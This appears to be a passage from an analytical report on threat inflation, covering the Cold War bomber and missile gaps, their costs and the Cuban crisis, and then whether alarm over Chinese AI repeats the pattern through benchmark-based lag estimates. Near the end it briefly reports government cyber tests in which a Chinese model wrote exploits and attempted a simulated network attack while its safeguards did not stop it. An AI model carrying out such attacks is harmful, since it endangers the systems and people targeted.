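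One explanation is that an armed service organises its training, promotions and budget around one way of fighting, so it emphasises the threats that suit this way of fighting and is slow to warn of dangers that would force it to change. Contractors rarely warn the public themselves, because everyone can see what they would gain. Instead, they pay nominally independent experts to write studies, and they spread factories and subcontracts across the country. Members of the congressional defence committees seldom question the threat used to justify a colleague's local contract, since they rely on similar claims for their own.

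Experts have subtler incentives. People who choose to study weapons tend to believe in using them, many think tanks depend on Pentagon money, and an analyst who hopes for a government job avoids offending future employers. These incentives lead analysts to speak selectively more often than to lie. They write about how to counter a danger but not about whether it is pressing. Some experts, such as Edward Feigenbaum on Japanese computers and John Prisco on Chinese quantum technology, also had companies that stood to gain from the alarm. The Cato Institute has an interest too, since its case for a restrained foreign policy is stronger if others are exaggerating threats.

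The missile estimates help test whether service interests shaped intelligence, because the agencies came to share much the same evidence but stood to gain from different answers. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, gave the highest figures, as service interest predicts. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. According to Garthoff, the CIA, the Army and the Navy took a long pause in Soviet testing in 1958 and 1959 as a sign of technical problems, but the Air Force took it to mean that the missile worked and that Moscow was already deploying it. Yet in 1961 the Air Force took urgent testing as a sign of faster deployment too.

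Kaufmann lists four signs that separate threat inflation from ordinary caution: claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, worst-case answers to many unrelated questions, double standards for evidence, and circular arguments.

The CIA's forecasts were also several times too high, and service interest does not explain this because the agency bought no missiles. The State Department bought none either, yet its analysts' forecasts were nearly as high as the Air Force's. The Cato Institute suggests that an independent agency might lean towards a service's view because the service's analysts persuade it, because compromise is safer than standing alone, or because it follows a president who has adopted the services' view.

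The president's influence cannot explain the CIA's overestimate, because Eisenhower doubted the missile gap. Compromise is more plausible, since the CIA's figures lay between the Army's and the Air Force's. Caution would also have raised the estimate. The CIA gained nothing from new missiles but could expect blame for a surprise attack, so it was in much the same position as the analyst in the invented example.

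Competition between the military services can expose exaggeration, as the Army's dissents did. The Cato Institute thinks this check has weakened since the Kennedy administration, when the services began to receive roughly constant shares of the defence budget. Each service now has more to gain from a larger total budget than from attacking the others' claims.

### Elections, headlines and boasts

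Rosenberg notes that politicians can also suffer much more political damage for seeming to underestimate an enemy than for overestimating one. She gives an exception from 2012, when President Obama mocked his opponent, Mitt Romney, for calling Russia the biggest geopolitical threat to the United States. Overestimating Russia hurt Romney, but largely because he seemed to be underestimating terrorism.

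Alarm also helps anyone who wants to change a policy. American government divides power among so many committees, agencies and interest groups that proposals are easy to block, but a sense of danger can overcome this resistance. When President Truman wanted money in 1947 to help Greece and Turkey resist communism, Senator Arthur Vandenberg reportedly advised him to "scare the hell out of the American people".

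If elections were the main cause of threat inflation, challengers would exaggerate and the party in office would reassure. That happened in 1960, when Kennedy, Johnson and Symington attacked an administration that wanted to limit defence spending. Eisenhower was right about the missiles, but he had a reason to play down the threat, so voters could not take his word for it. Elections explain the alarm over 5G less well, since one of the most dramatic claims came from William Barr, the serving attorney general.

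Most reporters cannot check such claims because the evidence is usually secret. Officials can also reward friendly coverage with access, and alarming stories attract more readers than cautious ones. The Cato Institute finds that reporting becomes more sceptical when officials disagree and leak information to undermine one another. In 1960 officials openly contradicted one another, but readers could not tell who was right.

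The rival country may also mislead observers. A weak country may boast to deter an attack, as the Soviet Union did under Khrushchev, and a country that is breaking a treaty will hide its weapons, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. Neither boasts nor silence are therefore good evidence of a country's strength, but American missile analysts interpreted both in the more alarming way.

Some boasts are meant for a domestic audience. The organisers of Japan's Fifth Generation project promised machines with human-like intelligence. They probably had their funders in mind, but foreign readers treated the promise as a forecast.

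### Does public debate correct the exaggeration?

In theory, democracies should catch exaggerated threats, because the citizens who would pay for a war or a weapons programme have good reason to examine the case for it. Political scientists call this process the marketplace of ideas. Kaufmann argues that it failed over Iraq in 2002 and 2003 for five reasons:

- The administration changed the question. Most experts thought that the United States could contain Saddam Hussein's ambitions in his own region, so officials talked instead about whether he might attack Americans directly.
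- The administration controlled the secret evidence.
- The president had more authority on foreign policy than his critics.
- The press, independent experts and the opposition party did not challenge him effectively.
- The attacks of 11 September 2001 had probably made the public less sceptical.

Changing the question can create a majority without changing anyone's mind about the old one. Suppose 60 of every 100 voters think containment is enough and 40 want war. If 25 of the 60 would support a war to prevent a direct attack on the United States, raising that fear produces a majority of 65 for war. Claims of a missile gap relied on a similar change. The United States was ahead in bombers and missiles combined, so people who wanted to show that it was falling behind counted only ICBMs.

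Kaufmann admits that one case cannot predict the future, but he thinks every cause except the shock of the attacks is built into American politics and could operate again. Ronald Krebs offered a different explanation in a published exchange, *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005). According to *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Krebs argued that the opposition could not have won once the administration had decided on war. He connected this to "rhetorical coercion", in which speakers frame an issue so that their opponents have no acceptable public reply.

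In *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat in International Politics* (2018), the political scientist John Mueller doubts that leaders can frighten people so easily. He compares warnings to mousetraps, of which more than 4,400 have been patented in America but only a few have made money. Most Americans have ignored warnings about genetically modified food, for instance. The share who called terrorism the country's most important problem rose from zero on the day before the September 2001 attacks to 46 per cent on the day after, which Mueller attributes to the attacks themselves. He argues that once the public is afraid of something, politicians gain more by catering to that fear than by calming it.

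The dissertation *The Missile Gap: A Moral Panic for an Atomic Age* describes a similar sequence, in which the public became concerned about Sputnik, then interest groups used that concern, and finally national leaders did. But in the polls that Donald Michael reviewed in 1958, the public was calmer than Washington, which is hard to reconcile with an alarm that began among ordinary people.

A more modest defence of public debate is that it corrects errors after they spread. Kaufmann notes that the political scientist Jack Snyder, whose work he uses to explain the marketplace of ideas, claimed only this. Debate worked quickly in some cases where outsiders could examine the evidence, such as the Chinese claim about breaking RSA encryption and the argument for subsidising high-definition television. The evidence that ended the missile gap was secret, so although outsiders could point out weaknesses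 in the official case, they could not have shown that the Soviet Union had only four launchers.

### How much of it is honest error?

Officials can exaggerate without any motive to do so. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025) asked nearly 1,900 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they rated as 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time.

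In another experiment, he asked half of a group whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and asked the other half the reverse. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 per cent, but over 280 questions they came to 110, because participants leaned towards whatever the question suggested.

An official asked whether a rival is racing to build missiles will therefore probably overestimate the chance, and Friedman suggests that this tendency may contribute to threat inflation. Overconfidence alone does not necessarily inflate threats. In the invented example, an analyst who was too sure of his median of 50 would have a sigma below 1 and would add a smaller safety margin.

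Friedman acknowledges that participants put less effort into a survey than they would into a real decision. He also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the analysts underconfident. But his survey still shows that people can make these errors with no budget or election at stake. Participants who first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence gave noticeably more accurate answers.

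The Cato Institute argues that scholars are too quick to blame misperception for exaggerated threats. It suggests that this explanation flatters scholars by giving them mistakes to correct, and that they neglect dishonesty because politicians hide it.

In her 2002 doctoral thesis, *National security panics*, Cramer tested eight explanations for the American alarms of 1950, 1960 and 1980, and found that domestic politics explained them best. She attributed the 1960 alarm to electoral competition and militarism. Uncertainty about Soviet missiles was greatest just after Sputnik in 1957 and had fallen sharply by 1960, but public fear rose to a peak that year. She also examined leaders' private deliberations and found none of the reasoning errors that psychological theories predict.

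Her evidence is more relevant to the public alarm than to the secret estimates. The election can explain why Americans heard so much about missiles in 1960, but not why CIA analysts, who weren't running for office, also expected hundreds of Soviet missiles. Caution and honest error probably account for most of the CIA's figure, while the interests of the armed services and political parties did more to spread it. By contrast, in Washington's response to Japan's computer project, the head of DARPA knowingly used a threat he did not believe in.

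Sincere and insincere claims can also become hard to tell apart over time. Cramer describes a "blowback" in which exaggerations shape leaders' own beliefs. The Cato Institute adds that new politicians learn the accepted warnings from their elders and repeat them because it is safe or because they believe them.

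## What did the exaggerated threats cost?

The cost of an exaggerated threat is the difference between what a country did and what it would have done with accurate information. Nobody can observe the latter, so every figure for the cost is an estimate. According to the Arms Control Association's history of the missile gap, nobody can know how much American policy would have changed with better information.

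Historians can still narrow the range of estimates by starting from the plans that existed before the alarm. If a navy plans 100 ships, hears a false warning and builds 160, the warning accounts for at most 60 ships. If the navy would have added 30 anyway for other reasons, the warning accounts for the other 30. If the navy built only the original 100 but finished them a year sooner, the warning cost only the extra money spent on building them faster.

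### The bombers

The B-47 entered service in 1951, three years before the Soviet Bison bomber appeared in public, so its programme cannot have begun as a response to the bomber gap. Popular accounts say that the United States built more than 2,000 B-47s and almost 750 B-52s to match an imaginary Soviet fleet, but the Air Force was also working towards a 1953 goal of 137 wings by the summer of 1957. In January 1956 it was on schedule, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lagging Research and Development*.

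The alarm sped up B-52 production. In mid-1955, after weeks of conflicting reports about Soviet air power, the Air Force secretary announced a 35 per cent faster production schedule, Time reported. This would give the Air Force eleven groups, about 500 aircraft, in 1958 instead of 1959. A year later the administration raised the planned peak rate to 20 aircraft a month, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

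When the Senate proposed extra money for the Air Force in 1956, Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's defence secretary, called the increase "phony" and said the Soviet Bison bomber was vastly inferior to the B-52, according to Papers Past's *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*. The $900 million that Congress added was about 2.6 per cent of a $34.9 billion defence budget. In May 1957, however, a House committee cut Eisenhower's next request by 7 per cent, or about $2.5 billion, partly because it thought the Soviet Union was less able or less willing to start a war (Papers Past's *Dollars for Defence*).

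The B-52 force eventually grew to 630 aircraft, three wings more than the 1955 plan. By Robert McNamara's 1961 figures, buying a wing and operating it for five years cost about $1.4 billion, including tankers and air-launched missiles. If the bomber gap caused all three extra wings, it cost roughly $4 billion over five years. The true figure is probably lower, because the Air Force also needed to replace its older bombers.

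### A thousand Minutemen

*The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kahan and Long, 1972) reports that Kennedy's officials took office believing the United States might soon fall behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Kennedy tripled the rate of Polaris submarine construction and doubled the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM that crews could keep in blast-resistant underground silos. He kept both programmes after the gap disappeared.

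*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, from September 1961, gives McNamara's reasons for recommending 1,000 Minutemen by mid-1967, 100 of them mobile. The Air Force wanted 2,600, including 300 mobile ones. McNamara still put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers, just as the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25.

McNamara based the number on what it would take to survive a surprise attack, strike Soviet bases and still hold Soviet cities at risk, not on the Soviet missiles that existed. His target list for 1967 allowed for roughly 500 to 1,500 Soviet ICBMs. Kahan and Long put the Soviet force that year at 730, so the forecast was sound, though the American build-up may have helped make it come true.

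His argument that the missiles were also insurance against a Soviet surge was weaker. He was expanding the factories to make more than 60 missiles a month, and he expected to detect a surge in time to respond. A new Minuteman would take about 26 months to deploy. The spare factory capacity also provided insurance, and it was much cheaper than finished missiles.

Politics explains part of the difference. Fred Kaplan told the JFK Library panel that the White House wanted 600 Minutemen, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000 and the bomber command wanted 10,000. When Kennedy asked McNamara why he had chosen 1,000, McNamara replied, "That's all I can get the Chiefs down to." In *Politics and Force Levels*, the Australian scholar Desmond Ball traces the build-up to programmes inherited from Eisenhower, the politics of the missile gap and bargaining inside the government. Timothy Naftali suspects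 that Kennedy asked for a history of the missile gap in 1963 to help him argue for a smaller Minuteman force.

Officials still doubted that the last few hundred missiles mattered. In December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, wrote in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* that 950 missiles would come very close to guaranteeing the destruction of the Soviet Union, even on pessimistic assumptions. In a critique that the State Department later published, an official put the chance of all the bad outcomes occurring together at 1 in 64 and asked how much insurance against that was worth buying. The force stopped at 1,000 missiles. Engineers later fitted more than half of them with three warheads each. War on the Rocks notes that this gave the Air Force about 2,100 warheads, close to the number of missiles it had first wanted.

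Each Minuteman cost about $5.5 million to buy and operate for five years. The 400 missiles above the White House's figure therefore cost about $2.2 billion, or 7 per cent of the $31.3 billion that McNamara planned to spend on long-range nuclear forces from 1963 to 1967. A Polaris submarine cost about $230 million on the same basis, so ten extra submarines would roughly double that cost. The number of submarines that the missile gap added is harder to estimate, because a faster schedule partly brought forward ships that the Navy would have bought anyway.

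Better intelligence also saved money. The Air Force and Navy proposals would have cost $9.7 billion more than McNamara's, and he rejected them because the extra weapons would destroy few additional targets. On his middle assumptions for 1967, either force would destroy 79 per cent of the floor space in the largest Soviet cities. The larger force would destroy 25 per cent of protected missile silos instead of 7, still leaving most intact. Had the Soviet Union already fielded hundreds of missiles, he would have found the larger request much harder to refuse.

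### The $5.8 trillion that the gaps did not cost

The $5.8 trillion total that writers on the arms race sometimes cite comes from Stephen Schwartz in *Atomic Audit* and covers the whole American nuclear effort from 1940. Schwartz counts $5.5 trillion spent by 1996 and some $340 billion for later waste disposal and dismantling. The total includes the wartime bomb project, which began before the Soviet Union was a nuclear rival, and $937 billion for defences against attack. About $1.2 trillion of it rests on the assumption that 15 per cent of spending on ordinary forces served nuclear missions. The 400 extra Minutemen cost roughly $10 billion in the same 1996 dollars, about 0.2 per cent of the total.

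Most of the growth in the arsenal had causes other than the missile gap. The arsenal grew from 841 weapons when Eisenhower took office to more than 22,000 when he left, and most of those were for use on the battlefield. Annual production peaked in 1960, before Kennedy took office. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for the warheads, so the armed services could ask for them without cutting anything else from their budgets. Schwartz also lists rivalry between the services, jobs in congressional districts, secrecy and fear of the Soviet Union as causes. Exaggerated estimates fed that fear, but so did real events, such as the first Soviet atomic test and the Korean War.

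One common argument is that each false alarm permanently raised spending. Wohlstetter denied this, and McNamara's plan gives him some support, since annual spending on long-range nuclear forces was to fall from $9.3 billion in 1962 to $4.1 billion in 1967. However, multi-year budget plans usually show lower spending in their later years because nobody has yet decided on the next weapons.

### Did the missile gap lead to the Cuban missile crisis?

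In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. The two countries came close to war over several days before Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Some scholars think the missile gap helped cause the crisis. They argue that the American build-up and the public exposure of Soviet weakness in October 1961 frightened Khrushchev into looking for a quick remedy.

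Kahan and Long think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba mainly to repair the nuclear balance. The Soviet Union had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba and cost far less than a crash programme of ICBMs. Placing them there doubled the number of warheads that Soviet missiles could deliver to American territory. Soviet leaders also knew that American satellites could now locate their few unprotected launch sites. After Roswell Gilpatric announced American superiority in a speech, the Soviet defence minister accused Washington of preparing a surprise nuclear attack.

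Soviet records released since then support part of this. Naftali says Khrushchev told the Soviet leadership that war was now possible, because the Americans would play "the game that we've been playing" and use their military strength to extract concessions.

The dates weaken the claim that the extra American missiles caused the Cuban deployment. Khrushchev decided on it in the spring of 1962, before any Minuteman was on duty. McNamara expected to have 1,565 bombers and 222 long-range missiles by the middle of that year, nearly all from programmes begun under Eisenhower. The Soviet Union would have been far behind even if nobody in Washington had believed in a missile gap. Khrushchev could foresee the larger American force, but cancelling 400 future missiles would have done little to reassure him.

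Khrushchev was also taking risks before the exposure. In June 1961, four months before Gilpatric's speech, he gave Kennedy an ultimatum over Berlin. He had other reasons to put missiles in Cuba, too. The United States had backed a failed invasion of the island in April 1961 and had its own missiles in Turkey and Italy. Kahan and Long, who wrote long before the Soviet archives opened, list these as secondary motives, but many later historians give more weight to Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba.

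Gilpatric's speech probably mattered more than the missiles. If Americans had never believed in the gap, the government would have had no reason to disprove it so publicly. But Kennedy's officials feared that if they stayed silent, Khrushchev would think his bluff still worked and push harder over Berlin.

The Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's historical office, takes nearly the opposite view and credits the American missile programmes with the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis. Nuclear superiority may have made Khrushchev more cautious, but the United States also had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba, and Kahan and Long think it is almost impossible to separate the two effects.

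If the missile gap contributed even slightly to the crisis, the added risk of nuclear war would outweigh the money spent. To use invented figures, if the crisis carried a 1 in 100 chance of a nuclear war that would kill 50 million people, the expected loss would be 500,000 lives. If the missile gap accounted for a tenth of that danger, its share would be 50,000 lives.

### The Soviet build-up that followed

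In 1961 McNamara advised Kennedy against seeking a force that could disarm the Soviet Union, partly because Soviet leaders would probably find that "intolerable" and an arms race might follow. He thought his own programme stopped short of such a force, but Soviet planners could not be sure that it did.

Kahan and Long argue that the retreat from Cuba made Soviet leaders more determined to catch up. Khrushchev sped up deployment of the SS-7 but refused the very expensive programme that many of his colleagues wanted. That refusal contributed to his fall in 1964, and his successors approved the programme early in 1965. The Soviet force grew from about 200 ICBMs in late 1964 to 340 in 1966 and 730 in 1967.

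Much of the Soviet build-up might have happened anyway. Khrushchev committed himself to missiles in 1959, before Kennedy took office. A wish for equality also cannot explain why the Soviet Union kept building until it had 1,601 launchers, well above the American number. The missile gap and its exposure probably made the build-up faster and perhaps larger, but there is little evidence that they caused it.

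### What the alarms left behind

Estimates of the benefits have the same weakness as estimates of the cost, since the government might have paid for the same things without a scare. The strongest case for a benefit is intelligence collection. Soviet secrecy created the need for the U-2 and the CORONA satellites, and the alarms made it urgent. They let a president tell whether a rival was bluffing, which he could not do from Khrushchev's speeches or a single spy's reports.

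The Arms Control Association concedes that the warnings after Sputnik in one sense produced a "necessary and overdue adjustment". American bombers stood in the open on known airfields, and in 1961 only about half were ready to take off within 15 minutes. Missiles in silos and submarines solved that problem before the Soviet Union had the force to exploit it. The education act passed after Sputnik also had lasting value, and later aid to American chip-equipment makers may have had some.

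### Warnings that people stop believing

A false alarm can also make people less willing to believe the next warning. Suppose that one feared threat in five is real, and that officials warn of 90 per cent of the real ones. If they also warn of 10 per cent of the imaginary ones, about 69 per cent of their warnings are right, but if they warn of half the imaginary ones, only about 31 per cent are. A sensible listener who acts only when a threat is more likely than not to be real would then ignore every warning, including the true ones.

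According to Wohlstetter, the missile estimators themselves became too sceptical in this way. Kaplan sees a close parallel between the missile gap and the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. In August 2013, after a chemical attack in Syria, the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to support military action and admitted that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. Parliament refused, even though the chemical attack had taken place.

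A warning can also come too early. In 1998 an American commission under Donald Rumsfeld concluded that several countries could deploy ICBMs within five years. None of them did, but North Korea tested one in 2017.

### The alarms compared

The prices below are not adjusted for inflation. They show what each response cost, not how much of that money was wasted. The figures for the bomber and missile gaps are the estimates worked out above.

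| Alarm | Main response | Price | What remained of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap | faster B-52 production and a larger force | up to about $4 billion over five years | B-52s, some still flying |
| Soviet lead in space | ARPA, NASA and the education act; later Apollo | $520 million for ARPA at first, $1 billion for education, about $25 billion for Apollo | research agencies, trained scientists, space technology |
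| Missile gap | 400 extra Minutemen and faster Polaris construction | about $2.2 billion over five years for the Minutemen, plus about $230 million for each extra submarine; possibly a share in the Cuban crisis | nuclear forces that could survive an attack; better spy satellites |
| Japanese computers | MCC, Alvey, ESPRIT and Strategic Computing | about $3 billion planned | links between companies and universities; parallel computers |
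| Japanese chips | SEMATECH and minimum prices | over $800 million in federal money, plus dearer memory chips | stronger equipment makers; perhaps Micron's survival |
| Japanese television | none, after the government refused $1.35 billion | nothing | not applicable |
| Chinese hypersonic weapons | faster American missile programmes | $4.7 billion requested for research in fiscal year 2023 alone | one battery of up to eight missiles by 2026 |
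| Chinese quantum technology | National Quantum Initiative Act | about $1.2 billion authorised over five years | basic research |
| Huawei's 5G equipment | removal from American and British networks | $4.98 billion in the United States, up to £2 billion in Britain | one possible route for spying closed |

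## Do claims about Chinese AI repeat the missile gap?

Nobody can yet assess the cost of the alarm over Chinese artificial intelligence, because the United States and China are still competing. The alarm reached the general public in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a step-by-step reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best model then sold by OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

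Andreessen's comparison of R1 to Sputnik fitted better than he may have intended, because people had also concluded too much from Sputnik. R1 showed that Chinese engineers could build a strong reasoning model, and many investors concluded that doing so took hardly any chips. They relied on DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for training V3, the model underlying R1, but DeepSeek had said that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research.

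Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a piece for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That claim is too sweeping, but R1 did not put China ahead. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, on which the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142 and OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scores 147.

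A bigger shock followed on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the next day that K3 had beaten the strongest American models on sale, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one evaluator's tests of web-page coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, a newsletter item whose headline put the gap at a couple of weeks.

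These claims come closest to the missile gap, but they alleged only a tie, or a Chinese lead on one kind of task. American officials mostly say that their country is ahead. President Trump said in September 2026 that "we are leading China, and all others". People who exaggerate usually overstate how fast the American lead is shrinking or what would happen if it vanished.

### What China has, and how much of it

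China has capable AI models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes a trial in which seven American and Chinese models built a website for a fictional coffee shop from the same instructions. Most of the sites worked fully, apart from a few design flaws. The work cost $11.91 with Kimi K3, $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. OpenAI's budget model cost $4.35, so American companies could compete on price too. Because nearly every model completed the task, the trial shows that they are good enough for it but not which is best.

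Quantity is harder to judge. Computing power is the nearest equivalent to a count of launchers, because a laboratory needs chips to train a model and more chips to run it for customers. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, says that one Chinese laboratory leader after another complains about access to chips. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a Stanford podcast from the summer of 2026, he added that demand for K3 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, was already hard to meet.

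Chhabra has a reason to favor this evidence because he wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports, but hardware comparisons support the same conclusion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, Huawei's next AI chip will perform at most 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's new Rubin chip. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, but labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

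This advantage has helped American companies less than one might expect. In *GLM-5.3* (2026), a post in the AI newsletter Interconnects, a researcher admits to a kind of denial about Chinese releases and finds it off-putting that the Americans, with so many more resources, "can't seem to pull away in capabilities". Chip counts are therefore a poor way to predict a lead, much as factory counts were a poor way to predict Soviet missiles.

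### How to measure a lag

A lag is the time one country's best models take to match the other's earlier results. To measure it, an evaluator tests a Chinese model and then looks for the date when an American model first scored as well.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, did this in April 2026 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) treated models as students and test questions as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the chance of a correct answer is

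1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI's software estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro's closest American match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

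DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two American models that were only about two months old. These results and CAISI's can both be accurate, because the tests differed. On public graduate-level science questions, CAISI found that V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On abstract puzzles that the organisers keep private, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 63. On CAISI's private test of translating programs into other programming languages, the scores were 44 and 60 per cent.

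Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and a test on which every model scores around 90 per cent hardly distinguishes them. A company can also choose which results to publish. CAISI says it committed to its list of tests before seeing the scores, which would prevent it from picking results afterwards. But the list could still happen to favour American models, because CAISI also chose the five subjects and weighted them equally.

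Even a good index leaves the length of China's lag uncertain. Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, at 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, score 149.7 and 153.5, which suggests a lag of about five months. But Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and the top is above that of GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the best American models at the time. On this evidence alone, the lag could have been anywhere from zero to more than eight months. Averages over many models are more reliable.

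A gap given as a percentage is easier to misread than one given in months. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors, reported that the best Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind the best American ones, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). On LiveBench, the ranking it used, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. If those scores are read as shares of correct answers, the DeepSeek model made about 14 per cent more mistakes. Only three of the fifteen highest-ranked models were Chinese.

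By late November another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, scored Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at 65 on its index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, a gap of 28 per cent. This was nine times the gap reported eight weeks earlier, but the real gap had not grown that much. The two rankings use different tests, Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests, and Anthropic had a newer model.

The table gives the main estimates. The Decoder, a news site, reported the figure from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Barry wrote *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch AI.

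| Who | Estimated lag | Method | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models: 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | index of many tests | independent, though OpenAI paid for one of its mathematics tests |
| Epoch AI | open-weight models behind closed ones: 4 months on average since January 2026 | same index | same |
| Barry | best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3: 6–7 months on cyber tasks | index of cyber tests | same |
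| UK AI Security Institute | open-weight models: 4–7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6–10 in early 2025 | its own tests | government body whose job is to find risks |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro: about 8 months | nine tests, two of them not public | US government, which competes with China |
| Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic | 6–9 months | company judgement | sells rival models and wants chip controls |
| Sasha Baker, OpenAI | about 6 months | "best guess" | sells rival models |
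| DeepSeek | about 2 months, as CAISI reads its results | tests that DeepSeek selected | sells the model |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | 3 per cent | one ranking | serves investors |

These estimates do not all compare the same things. Epoch's four-month figure is the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, whose makers keep the parameters secret, and both countries produce both kinds. Its seven-month figure is the lag of Chinese models behind American ones. Still, nearly every source except DeepSeek estimates a lag of four to nine months. Anthropic's figure agrees with those of evaluators who sell no models, so the company's commercial interest does not seem to have distorted it much.

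### What anyone can test and what stays hidden

CAISI could check DeepSeek's results because DeepSeek had published the model. CAISI's engineers ran V4 Pro on rented chips with the recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check their setup. Anyone with enough hardware can do the same. Analysts in 1960 had no comparable access to Soviet missiles, and had to infer their number from test launches and photographs of part of the country.

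Testing corrected the July alarm within a week. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports tests by the British and American institutes. They gave the model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to write programs that exploit them. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5.

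The institutes could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated K3's overall cyber ability from the 41 browser tasks alone. They also found K3 dangerous despite its lag. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no human defenders, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected systems.

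Some important information remains hidden, including unreleased models, so the lag between published models may differ from the lag between the best models each country has. Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and Alibaba offers its largest Qwen 4 model only through its own service. A laboratory that stopped publishing would become much harder to assess.

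The amount of computing power Chinese laboratories have is also secret. Colin Kahl, who hosted the Stanford podcast, mentioned evidence that they train models on smuggled Nvidia chips and reports that they rent others in places such as Malaysia. Outsiders can only roughly estimate how many smuggled and rented chips the laboratories use.

Military use is the least visible. Outsiders cannot tell from test scores whether an army has built a model into its targeting or planning, or whether the resulting system works. A country's lag in published models may matter little for military use, because its army can adapt a foreign one. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

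Outsiders also cannot tell how much the Chinese companies' progress depends on American models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Chhabra believes the American lead would be about 18 months without distillation. Baker, who heads national security policy at OpenAI, agrees it helps Chinese companies but thinks they would have very capable models anyway. Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. Nobody can observe what they would have built without it, so the 18-month figure lacks the support that the figure of six to nine months has.

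It is also hard to decide what to count. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that the available tests are imprecise and often inaccurate. Analysts in 1960 agreed on what a missile launcher was but could not find any, whereas anyone can run the AI tests but people disagree about which ones matter.

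### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Some Americans believe that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost all mental work. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the wartime atomic bomb project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He also advised the head of Palantir, an American company that sells AI software to the armed forces.

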